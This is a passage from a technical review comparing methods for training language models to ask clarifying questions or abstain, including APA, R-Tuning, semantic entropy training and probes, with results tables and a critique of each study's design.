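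| | APA, stock requests | 41.84 | 43.95 | 83.48 | 81.07 | 90.12 |
| | APA, written requests | 42.07 | 40.70 | 82.14 | 79.54 | 89.22 |
| Llama 2 13B | All gold labels | 38.39 | 34.37 | 76.82 | 75.27 | 83.00 |
| | APA, stock requests | 40.23 | 42.18 | 80.99 | 79.22 | 88.03 |
| | APA, written requests | 39.89 | 39.36 | 79.57 | 78.46 | 87.61 |

Both versions of APA beat full gold-label training in every column, though the margins on SituatedQA-Geo are under two points and some are close to zero.

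The largest margin, 10.2 points for Mistral on SituatedQA-Temp, is weak evidence of a difference. Each figure averages three training runs with different random seeds, and the gold-label runs for Mistral on that dataset had a standard deviation of 8.36. With only three runs per method, the gap is about twice its standard error. The 5.0-point gap for Llama 2 7B on the same dataset is stronger evidence, at about 3.5 standard errors. The large gaps that are most consistent across runs are on the datasets GPT-4o made. On AmbigTriviaQA, the 7.1-point gap for Mistral comes with standard deviations of about 0.6.

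But those sets are also the least natural. Few users would ask for "the middle name of a former U.S. president", and a model could do well on such questions just by flagging unspecified nouns.

A second score measures how well the models handle clear questions, and it drops if they answer ambiguous questions directly. APA usually scores highest here too, but for Llama 2 13B on SituatedQA-Geo, full gold-label training scored 37.58, while the two versions of APA scored 34.04 and 31.31. The gap was larger for Mistral on the same set, where a simpler baseline scored 47.34 and the better APA version scored 39.55. That baseline kept only the gold-ambiguous questions on which the model's output had the highest entropy. Its ambiguity F1 was within about a point of APA's for Llama 2 7B on all three GPT-4o sets, but far lower than APA's for Mistral. So combining human labels with a cruder uncertainty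 score works about as well as APA for some models.

An ambiguity F1 near 40 on SituatedQA-Temp means little without the score on clear questions, because a model can reach it by asking for clarification almost indiscriminately. An untuned Llama 2 7B that asks whenever its sampled answers agree too little scored 38.43, higher than the same model after full gold-label training. But it scored only 8.28 on clear questions, compared with 29.59 for the trained model, so it must have been asking about nearly everything.

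The grading also does not distinguish requests for clarification from refusals to answer. It counts a reply as a clarification request if it contains a word or phrase from a list that includes "ambiguous", "unclear", "not sure" and "clarify". A model that had only learned to say "I'm not sure" would pass, and so would the misdirected request about *The Old Man and the Sea*, which began by calling the question ambiguous.

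### Which part of the recipe helps

Full gold-label training and APA differ in the size of the training set, the balance of asking and answering, and the choice of clear questions. A better test of the label source changes only the questions that the model learns to query. Kim and colleagues ran this test with Llama 2 7B, and the results on SituatedQA-Geo were:

| Questions paired with a clarification request | Ambiguity F1 |
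|---|---|
| Gold-ambiguous, lowest information gain | 34.95 |
| Gold-ambiguous, random choice | 39.31 |
| Gold-ambiguous, highest information gain | 40.96 |
| Highest information gain, whatever the ambiguity label (APA) | 43.10 |

The first three rows all use questions that annotators called ambiguous, but the score is six points higher when training uses the questions with the highest information gain rather than the lowest. Compared with a random choice, the lowest-gain questions lower the score by 4.4 points and the highest-gain ones raise it by 1.7. This fits the argument that an ambiguity label does harm when the model has learned only one reading of the question, but the result could also arise if many of the low-gain questions were mislabelled.

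The last step, ignoring the ambiguity label, adds another 2.1 points. The training data then includes questions that annotators called clear, that the model answered wrongly, and that had a high information gain. Annotators may have missed a real ambiguity in some of these, such as "How many pages in a brave new world?", since page counts differ between editions. Others may just be hard questions, and training on them may teach the model to hold back when it is unsure. Either effect would raise the score under the keyword grading.

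In the paper's main results, a baseline of the same size as APA chose both its ambiguous and its clear questions at random and scored 37.17. The random-choice row above scored 39.31. An earlier version of the paper describes that row as using clear questions the model already answered correctly, which requires correctness labels. If that is the only difference between the two, it raised the score by 2.1 points. APA's total lead of 5.9 points over the random baseline would then consist of 2.1 points from correctness labels, 1.7 from ranking by information gain and 2.1 from ignoring the ambiguity label.

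These differences are small and come from one model on one test set, so the exact split is not very reliable. They still suggest that APA succeeds because it combines label sources, not simply because self-assessment beats gold labels.

### Performance on the original dataset

To judge whether APA helps "especially" out of distribution, we also need its results on AmbigQA, which only the earlier version of the paper reports. That version compared three ways of choosing the questions to query for Llama 2 7B, with the same clear questions each time. Its AmbigTriviaQA was a different dataset from the current version's, and the researchers had made it with GPT-3.5.

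| Test set | Gold-ambiguous, random | Gold-ambiguous, highest gain | APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (in-distribution) | 64.74 | 62.23 | 63.69 |
| SituatedQA-Geo | 36.23 | 41.19 | 42.05 |
| SituatedQA-Temp | 38.76 | 40.11 | 40.77 |
| AmbigTriviaQA | 50.63 | 59.16 | 61.34 |

Random choice beat APA by about one point on AmbigQA, but APA led by 5.8, 2.0 and 10.7 points on the new datasets. This is the best evidence for the word "especially" and makes the claim more credible, because a method that was better all round would have led on AmbigQA too. Ranking gold-ambiguous questions by information gain produced most of the advantage. Ignoring the ambiguity label added another 0.7 to 2.2 points.

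The earlier version also tracked how training changed the model's replies. After full gold-label training, the model needlessly asked for clarification on 18.6% of the clear AmbigQA questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 30.5% after APA, but APA fixed more of the ambiguous questions (65.2% against 52.8%). On SituatedQA-Geo, APA did better on both measures, with fewer needless requests (28.9% against 36.0%) and more ambiguous questions fixed (89.2% against 72.1%).

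Correctness was a poor guide to when the model should ask for clarification. Another baseline marked a gold-ambiguous question for clarification only if fewer than 10% of the model's sampled answers were right. The resulting model asked for clarification needlessly on 44.5% of the AmbigQA questions it had previously answered correctly, and on 58.8% of those from SituatedQA-Geo.

The dataset-cue argument predicts the reversal between AmbigQA and the new datasets if the cues are habits peculiar to AmbigQA's annotators. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) checked AmbigQA by hand and found such habits. Annotators had labelled "When did the Winter Olympic Games begin and where?" ambiguous, although it is just a two-part question. They had also labelled "What is the latest version of iPhone software?" ambiguous by supplying a different year for each reading, although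 "latest" has only one answer at any given time.

So APA may do better partly because its filter removes mistaken labels, regardless of what the model knows about a question's possible meanings. Retraining on corrected labels would test this. Tang and colleagues built a corrected set, but its 100 questions are far too few to train on.

### Does information gain measure ambiguity?

APA assumes that ambiguity depends on the model, and Tang and colleagues provide good evidence that it does. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of valid answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. For "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", the valid answers include Sterling Holloway (the 1967 film) and Scarlett Johansson (2016). To measure model ambiguity, the researchers gave each model human-written, clarified versions of the questions and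 checked which reference answers it produced reliably. Larger models generally produced more of these answers, but even the strongest model tested fell well short of producing them all.

It is less clear whether information gain detects this. Tang and colleagues compared methods for detecting whether a model knows at least two valid answers, including a modified version of the score, and most of the existing methods performed close to random guessing. Because their version replaced token entropy with semantic entropy and they tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, the result does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues. But it raises the possibility that APA's filter works for a reason other than the one its name suggests.

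One possible explanation is that the formula averages entropy over words, so adding predictable words to a question lowers the average whether or not the question was ambiguous. In the jury example, the first five positions contribute 14.0 to both totals, but the rewrite spreads that amount over 14 words instead of 8. The *Brave New World* question may be a real case, because its rewrite added "by aldous huxley", which is easy to predict after the title. Length cannot be the only factor, however, because Llama 2 7B expanded a question about an Indian television series into a much longer one and the gain stayed below the threshold. A control experiment could pad questions with predictable but uninformative words and measure how much the score rises.

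Tang and colleagues propose a more direct measure, called CircleClar. The model lists plausible answers to the original question. For each one, it writes a clarified question that should have that answer, then answers the clarified question ten times. An answer counts as known if it comes back in at least six of the ten attempts. On questions and database queries, CircleClar recovered the set of known answers more accurately than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

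The model then abstains if there are no known answers, answers if there is one, and asks for clarification if there are several. Tang and colleagues use this rule to choose replies without fine-tuning the model. If used to produce training labels, the rule would have an advantage over information gain because it separates questions the model should decline from questions it should ask the user to clarify. But confident errors would still count as known answers.

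### Training on the spread of human annotations

Part of APA's benefit from ranking questions might come simply from using a graded score, whether people or the model provide it. An ordinary ambiguity label is the same for a question that every annotator found ambiguous and one that barely met the threshold. Research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, shows that graded human labels can also improve training.

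In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Meissner, Thumwanit and colleagues (2021) used sentence pairs that five annotators had each marked as entailment, neutral or contradiction. If three chose entailment and two chose neutral, the usual gold label is just "entailment". They instead trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict the whole distribution, in this case (0.6, 0.4, 0), and compared it with a copy trained on majority labels for the same pairs.

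On two test sets with 100 annotations per pair, the model trained on distributions matched the spread of human judgments about 13% to 18% more closely than its counterpart. It was also slightly more accurate, at 75.5% against 75.0% on one set and 58.1% against 56.6% on the other. To test transfer, the researchers froze the model and trained a new output layer on film reviews. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.8% with a one-layer output and from 79.1% to 79.4% with two layers. These gains were consistent over five runs but very small. When the researchers instead trained on data with a single numerical rating per pair, which they had to convert into a distribution, accuracy rose on one test set and fell on the other.

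*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to state a probability for each label. The reward is highest when these probabilities match the annotators' distribution, and it gives extra weight to examples on which the annotators disagreed most. Accuracy on a natural language inference dataset was 76.8%, compared with 69.9% when the reward used majority labels. Without the extra weight for disagreement, accuracy was 73.6%, so a good part of the gain came from using the annotators' distributions. The model was tested on the task it was trained for, so the results provide little evidence about transfer.

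Neither study trained a model to ask questions, and the parallel with APA is incomplete. APA uses a graded score to select examples, but its training targets are still all-or-nothing. The closest human equivalent would be to have many annotators judge each AmbigQA question and train only on those that most of them found ambiguous. If that closed the gap with APA, APA's advantage would come from choosing clear-cut examples. If APA still transferred better, its match with the model's own knowledge would be a more likely explanation.

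Meissner and colleagues concede that, for a fixed number of annotations, labeling more examples once each would probably work better than labeling fewer examples several times. Information gain needs only extra computation, so it is attractive even if it is no better than a graded human label.

### Later ways to train clarification requests

More recent models may need less teaching about what ambiguity is. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them labelled ambiguous. The models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous, but still tended to answer it in ordinary use. The models in the APA study were much worse at recognising ambiguity. When Kim and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B and Mistral to judge the ambiguity of questions they had just answered, ambiguity F1 on SituatedQA-Geo was 8.18 for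 Llama 2 7B and zero for Mistral.

If a model can already detect ambiguous questions, training mainly has to teach it to respond to them by asking for clarification. A few examples might be enough, and the source of the labels might matter less than it did for Llama 2. Kim and colleagues' results cannot settle this, because all three of their models date from 2023.

Other researchers base the training signal on what happens after the model asks a clarifying question. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates a user's reply to each candidate question and scores the question by whether the model's final answer is right. It then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring options. For example, if a user asks about the London Olympics and means the 1948 Games, answering about the 2012 Games would be wrong, but asking which Games they mean would lead to the right answer, provided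 the model knows about the 1948 Games.

This method uses a correctness label for the whole exchange rather than for the first answer. The label therefore depends on what the model knows, as information gain is supposed to, while the reference answer guards against confident errors. The label should also discourage requests like the one about *The Old Man and the Sea*, because naming the book would not help the model find the right answer. APA does not check whether its requests are useful.

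*Let Me Clarify* also points out that a question may be ambiguous to one user and clear to another. Someone in Delhi who asks about "the first elected president" may see only one reading. Neither an AmbigQA label nor a score computed from the model and the question alone can reflect this difference. A simulated user can, but only if the simulation uses information about the person asking.

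## Fine-tuning experiments on questions the model cannot answer

When a question is clear but the model doesn't know the answer, researchers can train it to abstain using either correctness labels or its self-assessed uncertainty. Three studies have compared models fine-tuned on each. Self-assessed uncertainty did about as well as correctness labels in two studies and better in the third, though much of its lead there seems to come from a difference in how often the two methods taught the model to abstain.

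### R-Tuning and its label-free variant

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once and checked its answers against the references. They then fine-tuned the model to give the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if its first answer had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. At test time, "unsure" counted as abstaining.

In a variant called R-Tuning-U, the model answers each question ten times and the researchers compute the entropy of its answers. They then add "I am unsure" to the training examples for the half of the questions with the highest entropy. The variant still needs labels because, like the original version, it trains the model to state the reference answer even when the model didn't know it. Only the "sure" or "unsure" part comes from the model's own uncertainty.

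The researchers trained three models on half the subjects in each of two datasets, ParaRel (short factual questions) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), and tested them on both halves. They scored the models by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the answers from most to least confident, found the share of answers that were right from the top of the list down to each right answer, and averaged those shares. The earlier ten-question AUROC example has an average precision of 0.90. Each table cell gives the score (×100) for R-Tuning and then for R-Tuning-U.

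| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, training subjects | 93.2 / 93.3 | 93.6 / 94.4 | 94.4 / 95.4 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 69.4 / 72.0 | 74.6 / 76.4 | 77.3 / 80.9 |
| MMLU, training subjects | 25.0 / 24.6 | 59.1 / 64.7 | 68.9 / 66.0 |
| MMLU, new subjects | 24.8 / 25.5 | 68.7 / 67.7 | 77.4 / 72.7 |

On ParaRel, R-Tuning-U leads by less than a point on the training subjects and by 1.8 to 3.6 points on new ones, which fits the dataset-cue argument. The opposite happens on MMLU. With LLaMA-7B, R-Tuning-U leads by 5.6 points on the training subjects but trails by 1.0 on new ones, and with LLaMA-13B it trails by 2.9 points on the training subjects and 4.8 on new ones. The 3B model scores near chance on MMLU's four-option questions, so its results there are not very informative. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right,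 so these gaps don't only measure how well each version recognises its own errors.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. Part of their evidence is that R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of questions that were unanswerable for other reasons, such as a false premise or an invented concept, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused at most 35%. This would mean that refusal carries over to a new reason for not answering, which is the hardest kind of shift. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on this test, so we also need to know how often the R-Tuning models refuse similar questions that do have answers.

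### Semantic entropy as the training signal

Entropy over strings works poorly for sentence-length answers, so Tjandra and colleagues split their training questions by semantic entropy instead. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), BioASQ and SQuAD. SQuAD's questions are about Wikipedia passages, but the model was not given the passages. They trained Llama 3 8B on each dataset and tested it on the other three, then trained it on TriviaQA, NQ and BioASQ together and tested it on SQuAD. This gave 13 out-of-distribution tests for short answers and 13 for sentence-length answers.

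The researchers compared semantic entropy with two baselines, correctness labels (R-Tuning) and entropy over strings (R-Tuning-U). Unlike the 2023 originals, their versions of these baselines trained the model on its own answers instead of the reference answers, so none of the methods taught the model new facts.

Their measure, the accuracy-engagement distance (AED), treats a model's results on a test set of D questions as a point. If the model answers C questions correctly and I incorrectly, AED is the distance from that point to a perfect score, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

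AED = √[(I² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

In the paper's example, one model answers all 2,500 questions and gets 70% right. Both I and D − C are 750, so its AED is 750/2,500 = 0.30. Another model answers only ten questions and gets seven right. Its AED is √[(3² + 2,493²) / (2 × 2,500²)] = 0.705, which the paper rounds to 0.71. Lower is better, although the paper's text says AED is highest when every answer is correct. A perfect model scores 0, a model that gets everything wrong scores 1, and one that always abstains scores 0.707.

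AED fixes the trade-off between errors and abstentions. If one answer is treated as a small change, withholding an answer that has probability p of being wrong is expected to lower AED only when p × I > (1 − p) × (D − C). Since D − C can't be smaller than I, p must be above one half. AED therefore never favours withholding an answer that is more likely right than wrong, whereas a user asking about a drug dose might want the model to abstain at a 10% risk of error. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) leaves AED out because the metric evaluates a single combination of coverage and risk instead of the whole curve, which is a related limitation.

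The averages were:

| Test | Semantic entropy, 70B grouping | Semantic entropy, DeBERTa grouping | Correctness labels | String entropy | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, in-distribution | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.521 | 0.380 |
| Short answers, in-distribution | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.469 | 0.438 | 0.467 |
| Sentences, out-of-distribution | 0.406 | 0.432 | 0.438 | 0.541 | 0.425 |
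| Short answers, out-of-distribution | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.525 |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged whether two answers meant the same thing in one semantic entropy column, and DeBERTa, a much smaller model, did so in the other. With the 70B model, semantic entropy beat correctness labels in 11 of the 13 out-of-distribution tests with sentence-length answers and 12 of the 13 with short answers. The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 30.1%, is for semantic entropy compared with string entropy on familiar data. Compared with correctness labels, the out-of-distribution reduction is about 7% for either answer length.

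Semantic entropy's average lead over correctness labels was 0.035 and 0.041 on familiar data and 0.032 and 0.035 on new data, so its advantage did not grow when the data changed. With sentence-length answers, models trained with either correctness labels or the DeBERTa version did slightly worse on new datasets than the untrained model.

### How much of the lead comes from abstaining less

As described earlier, Tjandra and colleagues used correctness labels to choose the best of nine thresholds for each entropy score. This choice also adjusted the share of training questions that had "I don't know the answer" as the target. R-Tuning had no such freedom, because the model's error rate fixed that share.

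If this freedom matters, semantic entropy's lead should be largest when the training set is hard, because correctness labels then mark the most questions for abstention. The paper's detailed results largely fit this prediction. The table below uses the 70B grouping and averages the lead over the three datasets not used for training. It uses the untrained model's AED as its error rate, which assumes the model attempts every question.

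| Training set | Error rate, sentences | Lead of semantic entropy, sentences | Error rate, short answers | Lead of semantic entropy, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 20% | −0.005 | 25% | 0.021 |
| BioASQ | 35% | 0.004 | 41% | 0.012 |
| NQ | 43% | 0.052 | 56% | 0.063 |
| SQuAD | 59% | 0.082 | 71% | 0.075 |

After training on TriviaQA or BioASQ with sentence-length answers, the two methods performed almost equally. The large gaps appear after training on NQ or SQuAD, and they remain when SQuAD is excluded from the test sets. When a model was trained on SQuAD's correctness labels, the target answer was "I don't know" for more than half of its examples. On TriviaQA, where the untrained model is right about 80% of the time, training raised AED from 0.192 to 0.293, probably because the model had learned to abstain too often.

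An and colleagues tested the effect of this share by keeping the training set at 20,000 examples and changing only the proportion with "I don't know" as the target. As that proportion rose, the models gave fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the effect was strongest on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. So a researcher using correctness labels could perhaps get much of semantic entropy's advantage by discarding some of the "I don't know" examples from a hard dataset.

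Tjandra and colleagues also report results for all nine thresholds, which avoids the problem of selecting the best one. They found no method that was better overall for short answers. For sentence-length answers, semantic entropy with the 70B grouping gave the best combinations of right and wrong answers. This is stronger evidence for semantic entropy, although it comes from a single training run per threshold.

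Some of the benefit attributed to self-assessment may come from having a stronger model judge meaning. A model almost nine times the size of the 8B model being trained grouped the sampled answers, while the 8B model itself judged whether answers matched the references for the correctness labels. The DeBERTa version had less outside help, and its out-of-distribution lead over correctness labels with sentences was only 0.006.

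String entropy was at a disadvantage for a different reason. Ten samples that are all worded differently have an entropy of 2.30 nats, above the highest threshold tried (2.25), so the method marks the question for abstention at every threshold, even if the answers all mean the same thing. Its poor results on sentences therefore don't show that label-free training fails in general.

### A comparison that changes only the label

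Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) came closer to a fair test in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* They fine-tuned six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to give either their original answer or "I'm not sure." They trained one version of each model to abstain on the training questions it had answered wrongly, and the other to abstain on those where its answer had the lowest mean log-probability. Computing this score takes a single pass and needs no helper model.

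The training and test sets each had 700 questions, 300 from TriviaQA and 400 from PopQA, which asks about entities ranging from famous to obscure. For each model, the researchers set the log-probability threshold so that the label-free version would answer roughly as many questions as the version trained on correctness labels. A separate model from a third family, Gemma 2 27B, graded the test answers. The selective risks were:

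| Model | Untrained | Correctness labels | Self-assessed uncertainty | Coverage, self-assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.707 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.594 | 0.211 | 0.171 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.445 | 0.149 | 0.164 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.759 | 0.316 | 0.286 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.660 | 0.218 | 0.185 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.579 | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.19 |

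Both sources of labels greatly reduced the share of wrong answers. Self-assessment had the lower risk for five of the six models, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two methods overlapped for every model. Asaria and colleagues report finding no difference between the methods.

The overlapping intervals don't prove that the methods are equally good, because the test was too small to find a moderate difference. Qwen3 8B answered about 133 of the 700 questions after label-free training, so its risk of 0.179 has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Qwen3 1.7B answered only about 56, and its margin is nearly 12 points. The researchers trained each version once, so the intervals reflect only the choice of test questions and not variation between training runs. Two methods can also differ significantly even when their separate intervals overlap, so comparing them question by question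 would be better. The researchers suggest a formal test of equivalence.

The match in coverage was also loose, with the label-free versions answering 8% to 38% of the questions and the label-trained versions about 15% to 50%. A model that answers fewer questions can keep to easier ones, so the mismatch probably makes the label-free versions look better than they are, especially for the two smallest Qwen models. On the other hand, the correctness labels came from string matching, which can mark a right answer wrong because of its wording. Training on labels from a judge model might have worked better.

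The study provides little evidence about larger shifts. No entity appears in both the training and test sets, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering which people or places it had got wrong. But both sets mix the same two datasets in the same proportions, so a cue such as PopQA's typical wording would work just as well on the test set. The study therefore could not test the dataset-cue argument.

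Confident errors were the main weakness of the label-free method. Asaria and colleagues report that the model answered 39% of all items wrongly, and that 36% of all items were wrong answers given too confidently for the method to flag. These figures can't describe the models in the table, which answered only about 2% to 7% of all items wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong, which is about 6% of all items. The 36% must come from a setting with a looser threshold, where the model answered far more often. A stricter threshold removes many of these errors, but the model then answers fewer questions.

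### Removing borderline training examples

An and colleagues tested whether removing borderline questions from the training set helps. Their method, GeoDe, keeps only the quarter of questions farthest from a correctness probe's decision boundary.

They trained on TriviaQA and tested on it and three new datasets: NQ, SciQ and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions written to be hard for GPT-4. Their reliability score is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for correct answers to questions the original model got right and one for abstentions on questions it got wrong. The table shows results for the version of the probe that reads the model's activations just before it starts to answer.

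| Model | Training set | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Correctness labels, unfiltered | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| | Probe's predictions, unfiltered | 75.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 22.6 |
| | Probe's clearest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | Correctness labels, unfiltered | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |
| | Probe's predictions, unfiltered | 73.3 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 21.0 |
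| | Probe's clearest quarter (GeoDe) | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |

GeoDe beat unfiltered correctness labels on all four datasets for both models. For Llama, the gain was 2.7 points on TriviaQA and about 5 on each new dataset. For Qwen3, it was 2.6 points on TriviaQA and 2.9 on NQ, but less than 1 on SciQ and SimpleQA. Borderline examples therefore seem to do some harm on familiar questions, as expected from the label-noise argument, but whether they do more harm on new datasets depends on the model.

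The choice of training examples matters more than whether a probe labels them. Without filtering the examples, using the probe's predictions as labels improved some results and worsened others. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3 on the quarter of questions nearest the probe's boundary, its reliability on TriviaQA fell from 77.6 to 73.2. In the group closest to that boundary, the probe was barely better than chance at telling known questions from unknown ones.

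A simpler filter does nearly as well as GeoDe. An and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This raised Qwen3's reliability from 75.0 to 76.2 on TriviaQA and from 58.7 to 60.0 on NQ. These scores are below GeoDe's in the table but similar to those of another version of GeoDe that reads activations after the answer (75.6 and 60.0).

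The ten-sample filter addresses the weaknesses of both label sources. It removes most lucky guesses from the training set, because a guess is unlikely to be right ten times in a row, and it keeps confident errors with "I don't know" as the target. Researchers with reference answers can therefore use a model's consistency to clean the correctness labels without losing the information in them.

### Whether fine-tuning beats a threshold

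A researcher could also leave the model's weights unchanged, compute an uncertainty score for each new question, and withhold the answer if the score is above a threshold. The threshold can be moved at any time to change the share of questions the model answers. Fine-tuning for abstention needs to beat this simpler method, or at least match it with less computation.

The studies above mostly leave this question open. Tjandra and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with a model that had neither fine-tuning nor a threshold. Asaria and colleagues report that selecting answers by log-probability cut the area under the risk-coverage curve by 7% to 28% compared with no selection, but that curve uses the original model's scores, so it measures the threshold method itself. An and colleagues compared their method with two prompts and two other ways of fine-tuning.

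Zhang, Diao and colleagues compared R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U with a confidence threshold. For the threshold method, they fine-tuned a model on reference answers in the ordinary way, sampled ten answers per test question, and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. R-Tuning and R-Tuning-U both had higher average precision than this method in all twelve combinations of model and test set. On new ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 80.9 with R-Tuning-U and 69.1 with the threshold method. But ordinary fine-tuning may have damaged the calibration of the model used for the threshold method. Agreement among ten samples can also take only ten values, which leaves many ties in the ranking.

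In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared R-Tuning with a semantic entropy threshold on the original model. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with R-Tuning on each of NQ, PopQA and TriviaQA, and set each threshold so that the original model answered the same share of questions as the R-Tuned model. The threshold had lower selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) in all nine combinations, averaging 23.6% against 29.0% for R-Tuning.

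Their breakdown of selective risk helps to explain where fine-tuning could have an advantage. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate and c the coverage. Then

selective risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it withholds answers to 50, including 35 of the 40 it got wrong. If its other answers stay the same, the selective risk is 0.4/0.5 − 0 − 1 × 0.7 = 0.10, or 5 errors in 50 answers. If training also corrects two of those five errors, G_ans is 2/50 = 0.04 and the risk falls to 0.06.

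A threshold can't correct answers, so its G_ans is always zero. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers doesn't teach it new facts either, so the methods of Tjandra and colleagues and Asaria and colleagues would have to beat a threshold mainly by choosing better which answers to withhold. That seems hard for the label-free versions, because they learn to imitate a score that the threshold uses directly. In the same study, reinforcement learning that rewarded abstention beat the semantic entropy threshold on average, mainly because the trained models answered more questions correctly.

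Fine-tuning still has a practical advantage because a fine-tuned model abstains without extra samples, while the semantic entropy threshold needed ten extra answers to every question and a check of which ones meant the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained and tested on the same dataset each time, so their result does not show which method works better on a new one.

Uncertainty thresholds improve accuracy little when a model is nearly always confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested them on several thousand questions that a Mistral and a Qwen model had each answered with probability 0.95 or higher. Withholding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Correctness labels could help if the model's activations contain signs of error that its confidence doesn't show.

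Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, provide some evidence that training on correctness labels teaches abstention that carries over to new questions. They left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model to predict whether each answer was correct, using 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. For comparison, they calibrated the original model's P(True), its own estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, on other labelled answers and set a threshold on it. The trained selector answered 30.9% of new TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2% for the P(True) threshold, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%.

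They then applied both methods to NQ without recalibrating them. Their scoring rule gives zero for abstaining, a reward for a right answer and a larger penalty for a wrong one. The trained selector again did better than the P(True) threshold, but both scored below zero, which is what a model that always abstains would get. Some of what the selector learned carried over to NQ, but the cut-offs calibrated on TriviaQA let through too many wrong answers. Exact string matching may have marked some valid answers as wrong.

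## Experiments that read uncertainty from the model's internal states

The effect of the label source is hard to isolate in fine-tuning experiments, because the source also affects how often the model learns to abstain. Probes largely avoid this problem, since the language model stays frozen and its answers are the same whichever label the researcher uses. A probe experiment by Kossen and colleagues provides the most direct evidence that self-assessed uncertainty transfers better than correctness labels. In later work on familiar questions, correctness labels often do better, partly because some models repeat the same wrong answer in every sample.

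### How a probe isolates the label source

For every token it reads or writes, a language model computes a hidden state at each layer, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if h is (2, −1), w is (0.8, 0.5) and b is −0.3, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Training adjusts only w and b to fit the probabilities to a set of yes-or-no labels. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to memorise its training examples.

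Researchers compare label sources by training two probes on the same hidden states. The correctness probe learns to predict whether the model's answer is wrong, and the entropy probe learns to predict whether the semantic entropy is high. Both are then tested on how well they rank wrong answers as riskier than right ones. This gives the correctness probe an advantage on familiar data, because it was trained to predict what the test measures.

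The usual measure is AUROC, which depends only on how a probe ranks questions by risk. A label source that marks more training questions as risky therefore doesn't score better just because its probe is more cautious. But a good AUROC on a new dataset does not show that a threshold chosen on the old one still works.

### The semantic entropy probe experiment

Kossen and colleagues gave the models questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions (NQ) without supporting passages. Each model first wrote one answer, choosing the most probable token at each step. The researchers recorded the hidden states from that run and graded the answer to get the correctness label. For the entropy label, they sampled ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy.

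They then split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the point that minimized the total squared distance between each value and its group's mean. For five questions with entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 1.6 and 2.0, splitting between 0.5 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.21, while splitting between 0.3 and 0.5 gives 1.25, so the method chooses the wider gap. Putting half the questions in each group worked almost as well.

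The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and at the last token of the answer. Probes at the end of the answer predicted high entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse. A system could therefore decide to abstain before writing an answer.

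Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) gave short answers of about 15 characters. Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B gave sentence-length answers of about 100 characters. The researchers collected 2,000 training examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentence-length ones.

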